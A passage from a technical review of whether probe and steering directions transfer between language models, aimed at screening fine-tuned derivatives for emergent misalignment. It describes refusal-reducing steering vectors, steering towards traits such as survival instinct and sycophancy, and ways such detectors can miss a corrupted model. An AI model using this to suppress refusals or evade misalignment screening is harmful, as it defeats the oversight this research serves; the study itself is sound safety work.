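Sadeghi and Becker had also decided in advance to count a ratio of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and one below 0.5 as weak sharing. Only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma met the criteria for a shared probe without shared steering. Sentiment from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen counted as shared for both the probe and steering. The other nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio fell between 0.5 and 0.8. The 12 cases come from only three models, so a peculiarity of Gemma affects eight of them. Sadeghi and Becker describe the advantage of probes as a tendency.

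### A concept that depends on the model

Truthfulness and sentiment are properties of a text, so its labels are the same for every model. A third concept, "unknown", depends on the model. Each model answered each of 4,000 factual questions from PopQA six times and was allowed to say "I don't know". A question counted as unknown to a model if none of its six answers was correct. The probe used the activation at the end of the question, before the model answered.

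Carried probes for this concept kept 89 to 96% of the target's above-chance AUROC, and 82 to 92% on the $d'$ scale. They did better than the probes for the other two concepts, although the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). But most of the questions in the "unknown" class (68 to 92%, depending on the model) were ones the model had declined to answer, so a probe could do well by recognising obscure questions. The carried hallucination probes have the same weakness.

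Sadeghi and Becker steered each model towards "unknown" and counted how often a wrong answer turned into "I don't know". The table gives the rise in this rate, in percentage points, for questions on which the model had been wrong and inconsistent.

| Target | Its own mean difference | Carried mean differences | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44.4 | 13.2 (from Qwen), 14.4 (from Gemma) | 7 |
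| Qwen | 30.1 | 12.0 (from Llama), 23.9 (from Gemma) | 9 |
| Gemma | 18.3 | 10.4 (from Llama), 7.3 (from Qwen) | 1 |

The carried vectors reached 30 to 79% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, but a random direction would also produce some of that effect. Llama's vector raised abstention in Qwen by 12 points, only 3 more than a random direction did. The 12-point rise is 40% of the effect of Qwen's own vector, but the share falls to about a seventh when the random direction's effect is subtracted from both. Steering results of this size would be easy to overrate without a specificity control.

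### Fit and angle are poor guides

The maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on new Wikipedia sentences ($R^2$ of 0.48 to 0.70), but only 13 to 47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, which matter more here. Some of the lost steering effect may therefore come from errors in the map, in which case the models could share more than the steering results suggest.

A probe can still work despite such a poor fit because it depends on only one direction, while $R^2$ and retrieval accuracy depend on all of them. If activations varied equally along 100 directions and a map predicted 13 of them perfectly and the rest not at all, its $R^2$ would be 0.13, but a probe along one of those 13 would lose no accuracy. A probe can also fail despite a good overall fit, if the map misses the probe's direction.

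The angle between a carried direction and the target's own can also be a misleading check on whether the transfer worked. In Gemma, the carried sentiment vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with the model's own mean difference, yet they produced about 70% of its steering effect. Most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, and the carried vectors agreed with the corrected directions, which leave out much of this unrelated part.

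Cosines between probes can also mislead, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Two probes with a low cosine can rank texts almost identically if they differ only where the activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the plain cosine between truthfulness probes correlates only moderately (0.59) with how well a probe trained on one task works on another. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations predicted this transfer almost perfectly. Most of the comparisons between misalignment directions in different fine-tunes use plain cosines, so some of those directions may be either more or less interchangeable as probes than their cosines suggest.

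### What carries over to screening

Screening a derivative model requires only reading its activations, so it relies on detector transfer, which held up better than steering transfer. The maps are also easy to fit. Sadeghi and Becker used ordinary processors once they had the activations, and the texts needed no labels.

But how the source direction was computed matters a great deal. Under the probe rule, a mean difference worked about as well as a detector in the target model as it had in the source (correlation 0.98), so carrying it over didn't repair a bad probe. Gemma's mean differences reached AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 in the other models. A company that stores a plain contrast direction from one model might conclude that nothing transfers, when the direction was already a weak probe in the source model. It would do better to correct for the spread within classes before carrying the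 direction over, which takes more labelled responses than computing a mean does. The 50 response pairs that Haseeb and Tahir used can show spread along at most 98 directions in their model's 2,048-dimensional activation space.

Thresholds are a separate problem. AUROC ignores the constant in the probe rule, and the study didn't test whether a cut-off chosen in one model works in another. A company that has both the derivative and its base model can avoid the constant by running the same texts through both and subtracting the scores:

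$$(N^\top w)^\top h_{\text{derivative}}-(N^\top w)^\top h_{\text{base}}=(N^\top w)^\top(h_{\text{derivative}}-h_{\text{base}}).$$

The result is the carried probe's score for the shift. This works only if a map fitted on the base model also holds for the change that fine-tuning makes. Harmful fine-tuning could move activations along directions in which neutral texts hardly vary, and the ridge penalty pushes the carried probe's weights along those directions towards zero.

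The three concepts did not include misalignment, and none of the three models had been fine-tuned to misbehave. The truthfulness and sentiment probes distinguished between texts, using the same texts for all three models, whereas a misalignment probe has to distinguish a harmful model from a harmless one when both process the same text.

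## Transfer between sizes of one model family

Two sizes of Qwen2.5 have more in common than a Qwen model and a Llama model. They share a tokenizer, so any text gives the same tokens in both, and researchers can pair activations by position. They also share a design, a chat template and probably most of their training text. If misalignment directions transferred well between sizes, a company could make a small model misaligned, which takes little compute, and use its direction to screen derivatives of a much larger model.

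Transferring a direction between two sizes of one family still requires a map between their activations, because their widths and depths differ and developers usually train each size from its own random weights. McCann reports that an unmapped steering vector can have the opposite of its intended effect even between two copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. Staying within a family may also help only modestly, since the hallucination probes of Sudakov and colleagues worked only slightly better within families than across them.

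### A common feature space

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map connects the activations of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They assume that training data determines a universal set of features and that each model keeps a projection of it. If $u$ is a text's vector in the universal space, the activations of a small model $A$ and a large model $B$ are

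$$h_A=P_Au+b_A,\qquad h_B=P_Bu+b_B,$$

and the matrix that takes one to the other is

$$M=P_BP_A^{+}.$$

$P_A^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $P_A$, the closest equivalent to an inverse for a non-square matrix. The map first estimates $u$ from the small model's activation, then projects the estimate into the large model.

The estimate can't recover information that the small model discarded. Suppose $u$ has three entries, and the small model keeps the first two while the large one keeps all three. The map carries the first two exactly but can only estimate the third from its correlation with the others. Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304 and Gemma-2-9B a width of 3,584, so a linear map from the smaller model misses at least 1,280 of the larger model's dimensions. A carried probe has the same limit, because it scores the larger model's activations only after the reverse map has reduced them to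 2,304 dimensions.

Bello and colleagues' direct evidence for a common feature space is weak. They took sparse autoencoders for the two Gemma models, each with 16,384 feature vectors, and predicted the 2B model's vectors from the 9B model's by linear regression. The total error was about 114, which they consider small. But separately trained autoencoders normally list their features in unrelated orders, so the regression probably paired unrelated features. If each vector has length 1, as is usual, 3,584 unrelated predictors would leave an error of about

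$$\sqrt{16{,}384}\times\sqrt{1-\frac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}}\approx113.$$

The reported error is therefore about what chance would give. Random matrices gave larger errors, but perhaps only because their entries were larger.

The steering experiments don't depend on this comparison. Bello and colleagues fitted maps between layer 20 of each Gemma model on ten million tokens of general text, with some chat data for the instruction-tuned versions. They then computed a refusal vector in one model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and mapped it to the other. The mapped vector reduced refusals about as much as the target model's own vector did, both from small to large and from large to small. They averaged only 15 answers at each steering strength, so a single answer changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points.

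They also tested 13 traits with multiple-choice questions, including narcissism and willingness to use force for benevolent goals. For each trait, they steered Gemma-2-9B with its own vector and, separately, with the one carried from the 2B model, then correlated the two sets of answer preferences. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, but they don't establish that the carried vectors worked. The same model answered the same questions both times, so the correlation would be 1 without any steering. It would also stay high if the model's own vector shifted every preference by the same amount and the carried vector did nothing.

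Bello and colleagues also added the map's offset to each vector they transferred, although the offset should cancel for a steering vector. Every transferred vector therefore contains the same component, whatever the trait, and the paper describes no control with random vectors that would show that component's effect. They also note that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results with affine maps.

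### What survives the map

Chen and colleagues provide more detailed evidence from pairs of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 models. To check their maps, they ran text through the early layers of one model, mapped the activations, and used the other model to finish the prediction. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the prediction error was 3.08 nats per token, so the medium model did about as well with the mapped activations as the small model did alone (3.07), and worse than it did on its own (2.77). From Gemma-2-2B to 9B, the error was 3.28, worse than for either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

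They then transferred steering vectors that make Gemma answer English prompts in another language. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language. Without steering, that share was never above 1%.

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
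| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Average of all 20 languages | 32% | 22% | 54% | 29% |

For the 9B model, transfer worked well for some languages and failed for others, but the averages make it look moderately successful for all of them. The French result shows that a transferred vector can outperform the model's own.

Languages that are common in web text transferred better. Each model's own Greek vector worked about 85% of the time, so the Greek result can't be explained by the small model representing rare languages poorly. A more likely cause is the map, which Chen and colleagues fitted on English web pages that contain little Greek. A map fitted on neutral text could lose a misalignment direction in the same way.

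Transfer was weaker between the instruction-tuned Gemma models, where the vectors were meant to make answers follow formatting instructions. Chen and colleagues suspect the chat template is the cause. They computed these vectors at the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the template, but fitted the map on web text with no template tokens. Syed's misalignment directions were taken at the same token, so they could have the same problem.

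In a small test, probes trained on Pythia-70m transferred well to Pythia-160m. Applied to mapped activations from the larger model, they were about as accurate as probes trained on that model, averaged over eight classification tasks. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the tasks concern properties of the text rather than of the model.

To find out which features transfer between GPT-2 small and medium, Chen and colleagues rewrote sentences, changing the content but keeping the structure. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list, for example, is structural. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. Some features with a known function, such as regulating how confident a prediction is, kept that function.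 A feature for harmful intent would presumably count as semantic, so its transfer would be hard to predict from the average quality of the map.

The saving in computation applies to sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder transferred from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B left 42% of the variance unexplained, against 21% for the original in the 2B model, but transferred autoencoders were a good starting point for further training. In Pythia-160m, starting from one reduced the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30 to 50%, counting the computation used to fit the map but not to collect activations. Finding a single misalignment direction takes little computation, so transferring one mainly saves the work of making the large model misaligned.

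### Maps from the vocabulary

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fits a map from a small model to a large one without running any text through them. A model's output head has one row for each token, and the dot product of that row with the final activation determines how likely the token is to come next. Lee and colleagues sampled 100,000 tokens, fitted a matrix that predicts the large model's rows from the small model's, and applied it to steering vectors from the small model's middle layers.

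This can work because adding a token's row to the final activation makes that token more likely, and the residual stream carries much of what is added at earlier layers through to the end. The map therefore tends to preserve which words a vector promotes. For example, one vector makes Llama 3 8B prefer small immediate rewards to large later ones. After transfer to the 3B model, the tokens closest to the vector included "simpler" and "immediate".

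The method depends on a common vocabulary because it pairs rows by token. If row 5,000 stands for "dog" in one model and a comma in the other, a map fitted by matching row numbers is meaningless. When the tokenizers differ, researchers can fit the map using only the tokens that appear in both vocabularies, much as Murphy and Brostow used shared words to map output heads across families.

Lee and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models for seven behaviours, including refusal, survival instinct and cooperation with other AIs. In most cases the transferred vectors followed the same trend as the 8B model's own. These models may be unusually favourable for transfer, since Meta made the 1B and 3B models partly by pruning an 8B model. The similarity between token embeddings across model sizes was high in GPT-2 and Llama 3 but low in Gemma 2, on which they did not test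 steering.

An earlier experiment suggests that a shared vocabulary matters more for transfer than a shared model family. In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) learned a change to GPT-2 large's output embeddings that made its text less toxic, then transferred it to other models using a map between their embeddings. In the smallest GPT-2, the transferred change lowered the average worst-case toxicity score from 0.53 to 0.31, close to the 0.30 achieved by a change learned on that model. In GPT-2 medium, the score was 0.31 with the transferred change and 0.22 with one learned on that model. The transferred change also reduced toxicity in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from another developer that uses the GPT-2 tokenizer.

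### A much larger jump in size

Most of these experiments cover less than a tenfold difference in size, but *VERS* (2026) maps a direction for reasoning style from Qwen3-1.7B to other Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. At every size tested, steering with the mapped direction shortened the model's reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. The steering strength had to be tuned for each model, using separate data.

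The paper also uses a system trained on the 1.7B model that describes an activation in words and then rebuilds it from the description. This worked only partly for the larger models. The rebuilt activations explained 63% of the variance on the 1.7B model, but only 33 to 39% on activations mapped from the 8B and 30B models. A transferred probe could still work, since it needs the mapping to preserve only one direction.

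### How misalignment changes with size

Larger models often become more misaligned after the same fine-tuning, although much of the evidence compares models that differ in family as well as size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that parameter count correlated with emergent misalignment at 0.67 for models fine-tuned on insecure code and 0.90 for those fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. The correlation for code depends mostly on models above 200 billion parameters, which come from a few developers and differ in more than size.

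Comparisons within a family are rarer. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the medical fine-tuning by Chua and colleagues made about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers misaligned, but only 0 to 9% of Qwen3-8B's. They also cite Dickson and colleagues, who found the opposite tendency among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, though it was not statistically significant.

A different kind of training shows a clearer trend with size within one family. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trains Qwen3 models on their own answers, written after a fixed cue such as "Excellent". The change in compliance with harmful requests increased steadily with model size, from a slight fall at 0.6B to a rise of about 65 percentage points on two benchmarks at 32B. The small models were more compliant at the start, so they had less room to get worse. This training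 also doesn't use narrow harmful data, so the trend may not hold for emergent misalignment caused by such data.

There is less evidence on whether the direction itself changes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds misalignment vectors at different layers in different Qwen3.5 models, and adding one at layers 24 and 25 of the 27B model caused almost no misalignment. Misalignment in that model also increased when the vectors kept components along more directions. A single vector taken from a small model could therefore fail in a larger one because it is added at the wrong layer or because it captures only part of what the larger model uses.

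No published study appears to have transferred an emergent misalignment direction from a small model to a larger one in the same family. The closest results concern refusal and traits such as survival instinct, in models that had not been fine-tuned to misbehave. A direct test would fine-tune both sizes on the same harmful advice rather than on insecure code, which may produce too little misalignment in the small model to give a reliable direction. It would then check whether the transferred direction separates the large model fine-tuned on harmful advice from a copy fine-tuned on harmless advice.

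### From one release to the next

Successive releases, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, can differ more than two sizes of one release do. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 share most of their vocabulary, so their tokens are easy to pair. But Alibaba trained Qwen3 from scratch on about twice as much text, added a reasoning mode and changed the chat template. A direction from Qwen2.5-7B therefore needs a fitted map before it is meaningful in Qwen3-8B, and vice versa.

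Some new releases continue training from old weights. DeepSeek built V3.1 by training its V3 base model further, so V3.1 should largely keep the axes of V3's activation space, and a direction from V3 can at least be tried without a map between the two models. The direction may still lose much of its effect, as it did when Drake and Eberstadt moved one between Qwen2.5 checkpoints that shared only their pretraining. A company that doesn't know a release's history can compare the two models' embedding tables entry by entry, since nearly identical tables suggest shared starting weights.

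There also appears to be no published test of whether a misalignment direction transfers from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Tang and colleagues passed animal preferences between models from the two releases, but they did so by training one model on the other's outputs. Results within Qwen3 don't show whether a direction transfers between releases, because all Qwen3 sizes belong to the same release.

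## Common coordinates for several families: anchor prompts and shared dictionaries

A linear map connects one source model to one target model. Transferring directions both ways between every pair of five model families takes 5 × 4 = 20 maps, and ten families take 90. If all the models share one space, each needs only one link to it. Researchers can also average a direction over several source models there, which should cancel some of each model's peculiarities.

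### Describing an activation by its anchors

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced one way to build such a space, which is to describe each activation by its similarity to the model's activations on a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. The similarity to a given anchor is a single number in any two models, even if they differ in width and axes.

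Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use this idea to carry directions between families. Their anchors are 300 prompts from 15 benchmarks, including exam questions, maths problems, film reviews and 80 prompts from safety tests. They run the anchors through each model and take the activation $a_i$ at the last token of anchor $i$. They then subtract the average $\mu$ over all the anchors and scale each result to length 1:

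$$\hat a_i=\frac{a_i-\mu}{\lVert a_i-\mu\rVert}.$$

These vectors are the rows of a matrix $\hat A_m$ for model $m$. An activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1 get the anchor coordinates

$$p_m(h)=\hat A_m\,\frac{h-\mu_m}{\lVert h-\mu_m\rVert},\qquad u_m=\hat A_m v_m.$$

Both are lists of 300 numbers, whatever the model's width. The formula for directions leaves out $\mu$ because a direction is a difference between activations, so the mean has already cancelled. Kim and Han average the coordinates of a behaviour's direction over the set $S$ of source models, then project the average back into a new model:

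$$c=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{m\in S}u_m,\qquad v_{\text{new}}=\hat A_{\text{new}}^\top c.$$

The new model has to process only the 300 anchors, with no labelled examples of the behaviour.

This example uses three anchors, one source model of width 2 and a new model of width 3. The vectors are already centred and scaled.

| Anchor | Source model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
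| Maths problem | (0, 1) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Film review | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |

Suppose the source's direction for harmful requests is $(0.8,\ -0.6)$. Its dot products with the three anchors are 0.8, −0.6 and 0, so it points towards the harmful request, away from the maths problem and at right angles to the film review. In the new model, the same mixture of anchors gives

$$0.8\,(0,0,1)-0.6\,(-1,0,0)+0\,(0.8,0,-0.6)=(0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8).$$

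This is exactly right, since the new model's anchors are the source's with $(x,\ y)$ turned into $(-y,\ 0,\ x)$.

The method isn't always exact, even when the two models match perfectly. The source direction $(1,\ 0)$ should become $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$, but its coordinates are 1, 0 and −0.6, which give $(-0.48,\ 0,\ 1.36)$, with a cosine of 0.94 to the right answer. This error arises because projecting back stretches the directions along which the anchors vary most. The result must also be a weighted sum of the anchors, and 300 centred anchors span at most 299 of the 4,096 dimensions in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B.

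With one source model $A$ and a new model $B$, the two steps combine into $v_{\text{new}}=\hat A_B^\top\hat A_A v$. The product $\hat A_B^\top\hat A_A$ is the matrix $C_{BA}$ from ridge regression, computed on anchors scaled to length 1. A ridge map with a very large penalty is proportional to $C_{BA}$, so the anchor method resembles a heavily penalised linear map fitted on 300 prompts. At that extreme, the rules for transferring probes and steering vectors give the same result. The anchor method uses one vector for both, although Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe and the best steering vector often differ, most of all in Gemma.

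### Four families that agree and one that doesn't

Kim and Han tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B on ten behaviours. For each behaviour and model, they computed a direction as the mean difference between 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. In anchor coordinates, directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but 0.19 between Gemma and those four. Gemma's cosines with the others were about 0.6 for maths, 0.2 to 0.3 for refusal, and slightly negative for science and factual questions.

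The 0.79 is somewhat inflated, because Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise agreement between families. The choice of layer matters less for detection, where using the same relative depth in every model gave almost the same average AUROC.

For detection, they trained probes on the anchor coordinates of four models and tested them on the fifth. One set of probes separated each behaviour's positive prompts from its negative ones. Another classifier, given only positive prompts, predicted which of the ten behaviours each belonged to. The table gives AUROCs for the first task and recall for the second, which is the share of a behaviour's prompts that the classifier labelled correctly.

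| Behaviour | Positive and negative prompts | AUROC, four-family mean | AUROC, Gemma | Recall, four-family mean | Recall, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful and benign requests | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Maths | Maths problems and other exam questions | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Science | Science and non-science questions | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Factual | Exam and opinion-survey questions | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
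| Sycophancy | Prompts that do and don't invite it | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Toxicity | Toxic comments and news items | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative reviews | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Emotion | Angry and joyful messages | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Gender bias | Two sets from a bias test | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Race bias | Two sets from a bias test | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

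When Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi was the held-out model, the AUROC averaged 0.95 and the classifier identified the right behaviour 83% of the time. When Gemma was held out, the AUROC averaged 0.74 and the classifier was right 16% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 and the right behaviour 10% of the time.

Gemma's failures differed by topic. In maths, the carried probe ranked Gemma's prompts almost perfectly, but the ten-way classifier recognised only 1% of them. Gemma's coordinates therefore contained the information but lay on the wrong side of boundaries learned from other models. A screen that reused another family's threshold could fail on Gemma in the same way, even if it ranked prompts well. For science and emotion, the probe's ranking was close to chance.

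With Mistral as the new model, probes trained only on Llama or only on Qwen picked the right behaviour 80% of the time, nearly as often as probes trained on all four sources (84%) or on pairs (83% on average). Cutting the anchors from 300 to 75 made almost no difference. Probes trained only on Gemma picked the right behaviour just 47% of the time but still had an AUROC of 0.92, so Gemma was a much better source than target. Syed reports a similar asymmetry for misalignment directions, with Gemma as a strong source and a resistant target.

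### Steering Mistral

Kim and Han also steered Mistral with directions averaged over the other four models. The table shows how much each score changed between subtracting and adding the vector at the highest strength tested.

| Behaviour | Carried direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, original benchmark | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
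| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

For refusal, the carried direction worked nearly as well as Mistral's own and far better than the random one. The refusal score is the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe, so an evasive or useless answer also counts as a refusal. For sentiment and emotion, the carried direction had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own. Steering had no consistent effect on the two bias measures. In maths, large steps along any vector, including the random one, cut accuracy from 64% to between 3% and 15%.

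The random control is a single vector, but the gap for refusal is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. These results are better evidence for shared directions than the detection results, because a direction that only detects harmful requests would not necessarily change Mistral's answers. However, they still concern trained refusal behaviour in an ordinary Mistral model.

### Is Gemma different, or is the method?

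Gemma's low cosines could mean that it represents these behaviours differently from the other families, or they could come from the way the anchor method measures similarity. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that cosine similarity works badly when activations vary much more along some directions than others, as they usually do in transformers. A few dominant directions then determine every coordinate, and randomly chosen anchors may largely duplicate one another.

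Svendsen and colleagues learn the anchors as mixtures of examples and replace the cosine with

$$s(h,a)=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. The inverse reduces the weight of dominant directions, much as it does in the best linear probe. They trained a sentiment classifier on an English encoder's coordinates and applied it to French reviews in a French encoder. Its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose from 69 with random anchors and cosines to 92, close to the 94 of a classifier trained on the French encoder directly. They haven't tested Kim and Han's behaviours in Gemma, so it remains unknown how much of the gap this would close.

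*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026), a follow-up by the creators of the anchor method, makes it harder to treat Gemma as a special case. Its method trains a shared space instead of computing one from anchors. Each model has an encoder into the space and a decoder out of it, and adding a new model requires training only its own pair, on unlabelled text. Probes trained on Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 had an average AUROC of 0.96 when applied unchanged to OLMo-2. Across models, directions in the shared space had an average cosine of 0.82 for the same behaviour and −0.01 for different behaviours.

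The method applies only to models that pass a compatibility test. Kim and colleagues fitted ridge maps between each candidate model and Llama-3.2-3B, then checked how often a mapped activation retrieved the right one of 4,096 texts. Retrieval succeeded at least 98% of the time for four models, but only 1% of the time for Gemma-3-4B, 2% for Phi-3.5-mini and 3% for Mistral-7B. Mistral and Phi belong to the families that agreed closely in anchor coordinates, so which families are compatible depends on the method.

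No result fell between 5% and 98%, which looks more like a technical fault than a gradual difference in what the models represent. Tokenizers are one possible cause. Llama-3.2 and the four models that passed all use byte-level tokenizers, while four of the five that failed use SentencePiece, which treats spaces differently. If the procedure paired these models' tokens wrongly, no map could work. The paper reports how well token boundaries match only for the models that passed. Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps between Gemma-3-12B and two other families, using the last tokens of whole or shortened sentences, and these maps explained about half or more of the variance.

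### The detector reads the prompt

The AUROC of 0.95 is only weak evidence that these coordinates could reveal a corrupted model. The probes distinguish between texts rather than models, as do the truthfulness and sentiment probes that Sadeghi and Becker transferred. A high refusal score means only that the user has asked for something harmful, and a misaligned Llama could recognise that as well as an ordinary one does.

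Some of the contrasts are also very easy to distinguish. The toxicity probe separates online comments from news items, so it could succeed without representing toxicity. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier only on the words and word pairs in prompts for nine similar behaviours, and it picked the right behaviour 80% of the time. The classifier transferred between models scored a similar 83% on ten behaviours, though the setups differ somewhat. Successful transfer may therefore show mainly that all these models represent the topic of a prompt.

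Comparing a derivative with its base model on the same prompts would avoid this problem, but using the anchor method in the obvious way would hide part of the difference. Suppose that harmful fine-tuning moves every activation by the same vector $s$. If we compute the derivative's anchors from the derivative itself, their mean moves by $s$ too, and

$$(h+s)-(\mu+s)=h-\mu.$$

The derivative gets exactly the same coordinates as its base, so the shift direction, which is the average movement, disappears. To keep the shift direction, a company would have to use the base model's anchors and mean for both models. Kim and colleagues' encoders also subtract each model's mean, so a derivative should go through its base model's encoder.

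### One dictionary for two models

Anchor coordinates mix many concepts, so a difference between two models' coordinates is hard to interpret. A crosscoder instead learns a dictionary of features for both models, most of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. It extends the sparse autoencoder to a pair of models. Given matched activations $x^A$ and $x^B$, it computes

$$f=\mathrm{TopK}\!\left(\frac{W^A x^A+W^B x^B}{2}\right),\qquad \hat x^A=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat x^B=\sum_i f_i\,d_i^B.$$

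TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the few remaining features can be used to reconstruct both activations. Each feature $i$ has one strength, $f_i$, and two directions, $d_i^A$ in the first model and $d_i^B$ in the second. Each pair matches a direction in one model to its counterpart in the other.

A feature that only one model uses should have a direction of length zero in the other. Standard crosscoders rarely learn such features, because training favors features that help reconstruct both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserve 5% of the dictionary for each model and fix those features' directions in the other model at zero. In tests on synthetic data with known differences, this method found more of the true differences but usually also more false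 ones.

They trained this version on 100 million matched pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, half from web text and half from chats. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with about 200 active at a time, and explained 82% of the variance. Collecting the activations took about a day on three high-end processors, and training took another day on one. Claude Opus 4.1 described the features based on the texts that activated them most and flagged potentially harmful features.

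One of the features reserved for Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Adding it made Qwen produce propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, a subject it normally refuses to discuss, and subtracting it gave a more truthful answer. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's part of the dictionary contained a feature for American exceptionalism. Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B and found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds.

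To check whether a feature belonged to only one model, the researchers used a separately trained linear map to transfer it to the other model, then steered both models with it. Claude rated the similarity of the effects and gave all the political features the lowest rating, so the map had failed to transfer their effects. Steering on 30 prompts also changed the intended political attitude in one model but left the other almost unchanged.

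These checks cover selected successes. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features reserved for one model don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen. Retraining with other random seeds always recovered the Communist Party feature, but not always the American or narrower Chinese ones. A feature can also be exclusive to one model even when both models can discuss the concept. Llama, for example, can discuss the Communist Party's positions but seems to have no single direction that matches Qwen's. If fine-tuning makes a model misbehave through a direction like that, the other family will have no matching direction to transfer it to.

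### Carrying a sycophancy vector

Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the dictionary to carry steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They computed vectors for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour in Llama, without using the crosscoder. For each vector $v^A$, they picked the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions:

$$v^B=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos(d_i^A,\ v^A).$$

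They then rescaled the result to the original vector's length. Steering Qwen with the rescaled vector made it sycophantic, much as the original had made Llama.

The evidence for this similarity is mainly sample answers, which can't show how often the effect occurs or how it compares with the effect of Qwen's own vector. The sycophancy vector also matched the dictionary only loosely. Its closest feature had a cosine of 0.38 with it, and so accounts for about 14% of its squared length. The transfer may have worked anyway because several features each captured part of the vector, but a more specific trait could be lost when the features are averaged.

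Such crosscoders are of limited practical use for screening because choosing the active features requires activations from both models. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's preliminary experiments, the method also had trouble isolating differences between a base model and its own fine-tune, which is the comparison that screening requires.

Newer dictionaries address the first problem. *SharedSAE* covers Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 models with about 1 billion parameters. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone determines which features are used, so that each model can later use the dictionary without the others. A new model can be added without changing the dictionary. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines a common dictionary with a private one for each model, and training determines how the features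 are divided between them.

*SharedSAE* also gives reason to doubt that Gemma is fundamentally different. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same four models explained only 23% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 68 to 69% in the other three. *SharedSAE*, which among other changes puts the models' activations on the same scale before selecting features for them jointly, explained 82% in Gemma, compared with 87% for a dictionary trained on Gemma alone. A shared dictionary can explain most of the variance in Gemma's activations even if Gemma's directions for particular behaviours don't match those of other models, but a poor result from one method is weak evidence of such a mismatch.

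## Tests of emergent misalignment directions across four model families

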